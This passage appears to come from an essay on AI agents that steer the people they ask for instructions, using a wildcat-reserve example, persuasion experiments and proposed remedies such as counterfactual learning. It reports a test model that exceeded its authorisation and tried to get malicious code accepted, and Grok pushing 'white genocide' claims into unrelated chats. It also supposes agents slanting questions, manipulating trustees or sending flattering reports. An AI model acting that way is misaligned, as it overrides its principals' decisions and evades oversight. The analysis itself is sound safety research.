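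Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that Claude Code normally waits indefinitely for an answer, but users can set a time limit, after which it proceeds with whichever option was already selected on the screen. If that was the recommended option, Claude's preference would be recorded as the user's answer. Claude also has some control over when to ask. According to release notes reproduced in *Compare Versions*, it now uses the multiple-choice prompt only for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself", whereas it used to ask even when it had enough context to proceed. This spares users needless questions, but it lets Claude judge which decisions are the user's to make.

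None of this suggests that Claude favours easier work in its menus. Most users of a programming agent want its opinion, and they can test the program it writes, but the reserve's trustees would have much less to check a menu against.

### How far can an AI move people?

Whether steering is worth worrying about depends partly on how well it works, and the results of the best recent experiments seem at first to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

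| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and still lost, by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as they did. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted well how far people's opinions moved. An AI that sent its question about hybrids with a long briefing would have the same advantage. The trustees might not catch its errors either, because people's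 sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI increased the average gift by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for talking with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The size of the effect depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. As a group, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

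In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

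The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. That is equivalent to shifting the vote on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the smaller effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But this explains only part of the difference. Among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared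 with 212 in the open one.

A clarification query doesn't fit either condition. The agent can raise the matter itself by asking, and the principal then has to think about the matter on which the agent might want a particular answer. Yet the principal expects a request for instructions, not an argument. The closest match in the study by Velez and colleagues is a smaller test they ran to check their method. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to take a rosier view than usual with some of the participants. That moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the secret campaign and half as much as the open conversation, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101. If I had to pick one number for the effect of a slanted clarification query, I would pick 0.168, though nobody in the experiment was giving the chatbot instructions.

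Small shifts also add up on a board. Suppose six trustees decide independently, each equally likely to choose ancestry or way of life, and the AI needs four votes for ancestry. It would get them 34 per cent of the time. Raising each trustee's chance of choosing ancestry by 1 percentage point would increase that to 36 per cent, and raising it by 21 points would increase it to 76 per cent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about the reserve, where the AI needs the answer only on the day it asks. If it releases captive-bred cats the following week, the trustees can't undo the release by changing their minds in the autumn.

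People notice some steering. Users of the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so most users probably noticed nothing wrong. A trustee who gets one question about hybrids has far less evidence to judge by than someone who has used a chatbot for two months.

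### Steering that nobody intended

Suppose the trustees receive a question that lists the replacement plan first, describes it at length and leaves out restoring habitat. The AI may have predicted that this wording would lead them to choose the easier goal. Its developer may have told it to favour captive breeding. It may have picked up the habit in training, because questions like this one tended to end in finished tasks. Or it may have read more about captive breeding than about hybrids. The trustees would get the same email in each case, and would be equally likely to be swayed by it.

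The cause of the slant still matters to anyone who wants to fix it. A researcher could look for the cause by changing which goal is easy. If the AI's question favours ancestry when replacing the hybrids scores 10, but way of life when protecting them scores 15, the payoffs are causing the slant. If it favours ancestry both times, the slant has another cause, and correcting the payoffs won't remove it. This test can't distinguish a deliberate plan from a habit learned in training, since both would follow the payoffs.

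Unintended steering may already be common in small matters. Amplifying studied which software tools Claude Code picks when building something, and found strong favourites. Claude mentioned Redux, a popular tool for keeping track of a program's data, 23 times but never as its first choice. Amplifying warns that it can't tell whether a tool that Claude recommends 90 per cent of the time is better or just appears more often in the training data. If the options Claude offers users are mostly these favourites, users will tend to settle on them, even though nobody intended that.

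The clearest case of a deployed chatbot pushing a view is much cruder. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were hard to miss, and they weren't an attempt to get instructions from users.

A case from testing comes closer to an agent influencing a person to complete its task. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a model trying to solve a cyber security challenge that summer went beyond what the testers had authorised. Among other things, it tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer wasn't the model's principal, and the model wasn't asking what its goal meant, but it did treat a person's decision as an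 obstacle to solving the challenge.

In neither case did an agent shape a question to get an easier goal. Outside the gridworld, that behavior is still a prediction based on the agent's incentive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the strong effects in persuasion studies have not shown up in the real world. The argument has some force for elections, because polls and votes can be checked for an effect. But a slanted clarification query leaves only an instruction from the principal, which the agent then carries out, so the record looks the same as if the agent had simply done as it was told.

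## Can steering be prevented when no answer is already correct?

An AI has an incentive to slant its question when the wording can change the goal it will be scored on. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that incentive, but most work best when somebody already has a goal for the AI to find, and on the reserve there may be no such goal.

### The answer the trustees would have given

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain one remedy, counterfactual learning. Suppose we tell an AI to pursue the goal that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. It can't change that goal, only find out what it is. If we tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can write one itself. We could instead tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the AI on. It could still write a note, but it wouldn't learn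 from the note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The general method works as follows:

1. The designer picks a default policy, such as phoning the chair and reading out a set question.
2. For each way the world might be, the AI works out what would happen if it followed that policy.
3. It applies the original learning rule to that imagined history, which gives it a goal.
4. It uses what it actually observes to judge which way the world is, and so which goal to pursue.

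If π is the default policy, μ a way the world might be and h a complete history, the probability of goal R is

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

An AI gains nothing by slanting its question or phoning the treasurer instead, because neither changes what the chair would have said in answer to the set question. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using causal diagrams. Under their assumptions, such an agent would want to influence people's feedback only to make it a better guide to what those people would have said under the default.

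The envelope works less well for hybrids. If the trustees would never have thought about hybrids without the AI, the envelope contains nothing about them. The trustees would answer a set question, but predicting their answer wouldn't amount to a decision by them, so the designer should have the AI actually ask the question.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real change of instructions. Suppose the AI surveys the glens, and the trustees change their minds after reading the results. If the default policy didn't include a survey, the AI would still follow the answer they would have given without one.

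### Treating replies as evidence

The other method that Everitt and colleagues describe is direct learning, in which the agent assumes that people have an intended goal and treats what they say as evidence about it. A slanted question produces worse evidence, so the agent has a reason to avoid asking one.

Suppose the AI gives the two readings equal weight, and the trustees' answer to a plain question matches what they intended 80 per cent of the time. The AI can expect 7.2 points if it asks that question. Suppose a slanted question would make the trustees say "ancestry" 90 per cent of the time if they intended ancestry and 60 per cent of the time if they intended way of life. An answer of "ancestry" would then raise the weight of the ancestry reading only from 0.5 to 0.6. The AI can expect 6.1 points if it asks the slanted question, so it should ask the plain one.

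The agent may have too strong an incentive to get information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to tell the agent how people's replies relate to their intended goal, because the agent never observes that goal and so can't learn the relationship.

If the trustees had no intention, their replies aren't evidence of one, but the AI will keep trying to estimate one. Suppose the old minutes lead the AI to put a weight of 0.9 on ancestry, and it considers the trustees' replies 80 per cent reliable. The trustees discuss it and tell the AI to protect the hybrids. The weight on ancestry falls only to about 0.69, so the AI replaces the hybrids anyway. Overruling the trustees might make sense if they were misreporting an old intention, but not if they were making a decision. The designer could tell the AI that whatever the trustees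 reply is right. But then the reply would no longer be evidence about a fixed goal, and the AI could again gain by steering it.

### Taking away the gain

A designer could also let the AI affect people but not count what it gains by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The paper's agent scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

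Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to score and easy to harm by deliberately changing it. On the reserve, the trustees' opinions would be delicate. The AI would score each way of asking the trustees as if it left them with the opinions they would have had after a default question. Counterfactual learning is a special case of this method.

The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning it is unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes, but even random recommendations changed those tastes somewhat. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. Trustees who have never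 thought about hybrids probably have much less stable views, and an AI with no motive to steer them could still do so by accident.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalised a recommender for changing users' preferences. The recommender scored points for items that suited users' current tastes. The penalised version was also scored on how well its items suited users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

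| Tastes used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the score for current tastes by about 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. Since the training rewarded all three, this mainly shows that the recommender learned what the researchers trained it to do. They had also designed the simulation so that an ordinary recommender would manipulate its users.

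The trustees have no starting preference about hybrids. If the AI were penalized for changing their view from "undecided", any answer would count as a change, and the AI could avoid the penalty by never asking. The designer could instead measure change from the view the trustees would form after reading a neutral leaflet, but whoever wrote the leaflet could influence that view.

### The default decides what is correct

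An uninfluenceable process needs a rule that assigns a correct goal to each way the world might be. The designer can try to match the rule to what the trustees intended, but has to stipulate one if they intended nothing.

The gridworld experiment with the two parents shows how much the stipulation matters. Armstrong and colleagues' default policy was to walk east three times, which takes the agent to the mother, so her answer was correct by construction. They could have chosen a default that sends the agent west to the father. The table shows the results of the same payoffs under each default when the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor".

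| Default policy | Correct career | Score for the counterfactual agent | Score for an agent that asks the mother, then takes the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the mother | Banker | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Go to the father | Doctor | 0.9 | −0.5 |

If the default had been to ask nobody, an even mixture of the two careers would have been correct, whatever the parents thought. Similarly, if the chair favours ancestry, a designer who makes phoning the chair the default has picked ancestry. The remedy moves the choice of precisification from the AI to the designer. This is an improvement if the designer has no stake in the answer and tells the trustees what the default is.

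A theorem shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, in which a fact about the world already settles the goal, but that goal may be one that nobody holds. For a chair and a treasurer with independent opinions, the equivalent process has the same strange goals as for the two parents. If both trustees favour ancestry, the goal is 1.5 times the ancestry scores minus half the way-of-life scores. This gives protecting the hybrids −4 points, although neither trustee would score it below zero. If they disagree, the goal is half the ancestry scores plus half the way-of-life scores. When the chair says "ancestry", the treasurer is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two goals is the ancestry goal. The theorem holds because there are usually more ways the world could be than records the agent could end up with, which leaves plenty of freedom to find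 goals with the right averages.

Armstrong and colleagues can also make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the goal after each action. If the chair favours ancestry, the treasurer favours way of life and the default is to phone the chair, the correction replaces the treasurer's answer with ancestry. The AI then gains nothing by phoning the treasurer, but the treasurer's opinion has no effect on the goal.

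### Protection that makes asking pointless

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either rewards influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious. An AI scored by people's final preferences is free to shape them. Using their initial preferences instead can lock those in, and the trustees have no initial preference about hybrids to use.

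One of the eight avoids choosing between preferences. It requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. It also rules out a plan if another plan is better according to some of those preferences and no worse according to the rest. Of the AI's four options on the reserve, only restoring habitat passes both tests.

Unfortunately, restoring habitat also beats asking. If the trustees are equally likely to choose either reading and the AI obeys them, asking scores an average of 5 on P1 and 4 on P2, while restoring habitat scores 6 and 5. The trustees would therefore never decide, because the AI would never ask them.

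An AI scored by whichever reading the trustees choose has a reason to influence their choice. Scoring it by both readings, whatever the trustees choose, may leave it with no reason to consult them. A designer who wants the trustees to decide probably has to accept some risk of steering and limit it in other ways.

### How much does riggability matter?

A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so Armstrong and colleagues concede that designers would have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. That is a serious limitation for indeterminate goals, because the trustees can't settle cases they haven't foreseen.

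But a riggable process isn't always worth rigging. Raising the chance of "ancestry" from 50 to 70 per cent gained the AI only 0.4 points, and adding 2 points to every score on P2 would remove that gain. The gain would return if a cheaper way to breed wildcats raised the score for replacing the hybrids. Still, keeping the incentive to rig small may be more realistic than eliminating it, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

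An uninfluenceable goal doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the designer permanently set the goal as "keep the trustees pleased with the reserve", the AI couldn't change it, but it could please them with flattering reports.

### Naming who decides

The trustees can prevent some steering by deciding in advance whom the AI must ask, when, and what happens if they disagree. The table shows how much the rule matters in an example with six trustees. Each is independently and equally likely to favour either reading, and the AI knows their views and wants to hear "ancestry".

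| Rule | "Ancestry" (per cent) | "Way of life" (per cent) | No decision (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one trustee can decide, and the AI chooses whom to ask | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| At least four must agree | 34 | 34 | 31 |
| All six must agree | 2 | 2 | 97 |

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires whoever deploys the system to declare such rules beforehand. By default, all the relevant principals must agree. If the rules don't cover a conflict, the system must escalate it. A language model may not settle it during the task, because nobody could audit how it did. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that serve different principals, starts from a similar problem. When no principal has authority over the others, they need to agree, adopt an arbitration policy in advance or accept an arbiter.

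The trustees could decide by majority and have the AI restore habitat if they tie, though they should choose this fallback carefully. If all six had to agree instead, an AI that preferred the fallback would only need to persuade one trustee to hold out.

Current models may not follow the rule even if the trustees write it down. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with several simulated users at once. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to developing new models while an engineer asks to continue. The AI is told how much authority each user has and must list the instructions it will follow. Even leading models often failed to apply priorities consistently when users' aims conflicted. Yang and colleagues suggest that models trained to serve one user may favour whoever sounds most assertive.

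Rank determined the correct answer in that test, but a board of six equal trustees has no such answer. The trustees would be safer if ordinary software counted their votes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such assistants, describes systems that already record whose authority an action rests on, but lists resolving conflicts between principals as future work.

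### Checking the question

The question could be written by someone with nothing to gain from the answer, such as a clerk, or by a second AI whose score doesn't depend on the answer. This removes the motive to slant the question, but a second AI could still slant it out of habits learned in training, which two copies of the same model would probably share. The writer might also have to rely on the first AI for facts about the cats. The trustees could reduce that problem by having a captive breeder and a defender of the hybrids check them.

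Another safeguard is to ask the question in more than one way. Suppose that, however the AI asks, the trustees have a 30 per cent chance of choosing ancestry and a 30 per cent chance of choosing way of life, with a 40 per cent chance that they follow the wording. If the AI slants the question towards ancestry, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting that answer and expects 9.4 points. If it must also ask a version slanted towards way of life, and must restore habitat if the answers conflict, it expects 7.6 points and can't gain by choosing which way to slant the first version.

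The check works best if different trustees see different versions. However, it can only show that the wording is affecting the answer. It can't recover an uninfluenced answer, because there may not be one. When the versions lead to different answers, the trustees should see both versions and discuss them before they decide.

People should also be able to reject all the options an AI offers. If the AI on the reserve offers only to replace the hybrids or protect them, a trustee could answer "neither" and ask what else is possible. The review of assistants that involve other people mentions a proposal to let people veto what an AI suggests. A veto helps only if it also limits what the AI can do next. After a rejection, the AI on the reserve should take only reversible steps until the trustees approve a plan.

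### A limit on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and they propose five broader constraints on how the systems do so.

| Constraint | What it requires | Difficulty on the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set people's immediate wants against their deeper values | The trustees may value both ancestry and wild living |
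| Reflective endorsement | People should still approve when they look back | They may approve partly because they made the choice |
| Bounded influence | Don't change preferences too much or too fast | Somebody has to say what they would have preferred otherwise |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make people's factual errors worse | The AI could still choose true facts that favour one side |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when their preferences are unclear | Delay may harm the cats |

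Empowerment under uncertainty suits an indeterminate goal best, because the AI doesn't need to know what the trustees want. On the reserve, the AI would favour restoring habitat while they decided. Bounded influence addresses steering most directly. The designer sets a total budget for changes in preference and a maximum for each step, and measures both against a baseline. If a clerk's question would get the answer "ancestry" half the time and the AI's question gets it 70 per cent of the time, the AI has used 20 percentage points of its budget.

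Kanwal and Tran don't test the constraints, and they leave the baseline and the size of the budget open. They acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements, and suggest that in education, for example, a human tutor might be a better baseline than no intervention. So the designer would still have to make the kind of stipulation that counterfactual learning requires.

They also separate what the AI does from how it presents options and asks for input, and make designers and institutions responsible for the latter. This supports having someone other than the AI write the question. But they later call for algorithms that plan the two together, which could give an AI control of the wording again.

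Their measure of influence can also miss some steering because it compares average preferences. If the AI persuaded the trustees to reverse their plan for the captive breeders' good and bad years, they would still choose ancestry half the time, so the AI's measured influence on that choice would be zero. To detect this, the designer would have to compare the trustees' choices with the baseline separately for good years and bad years.
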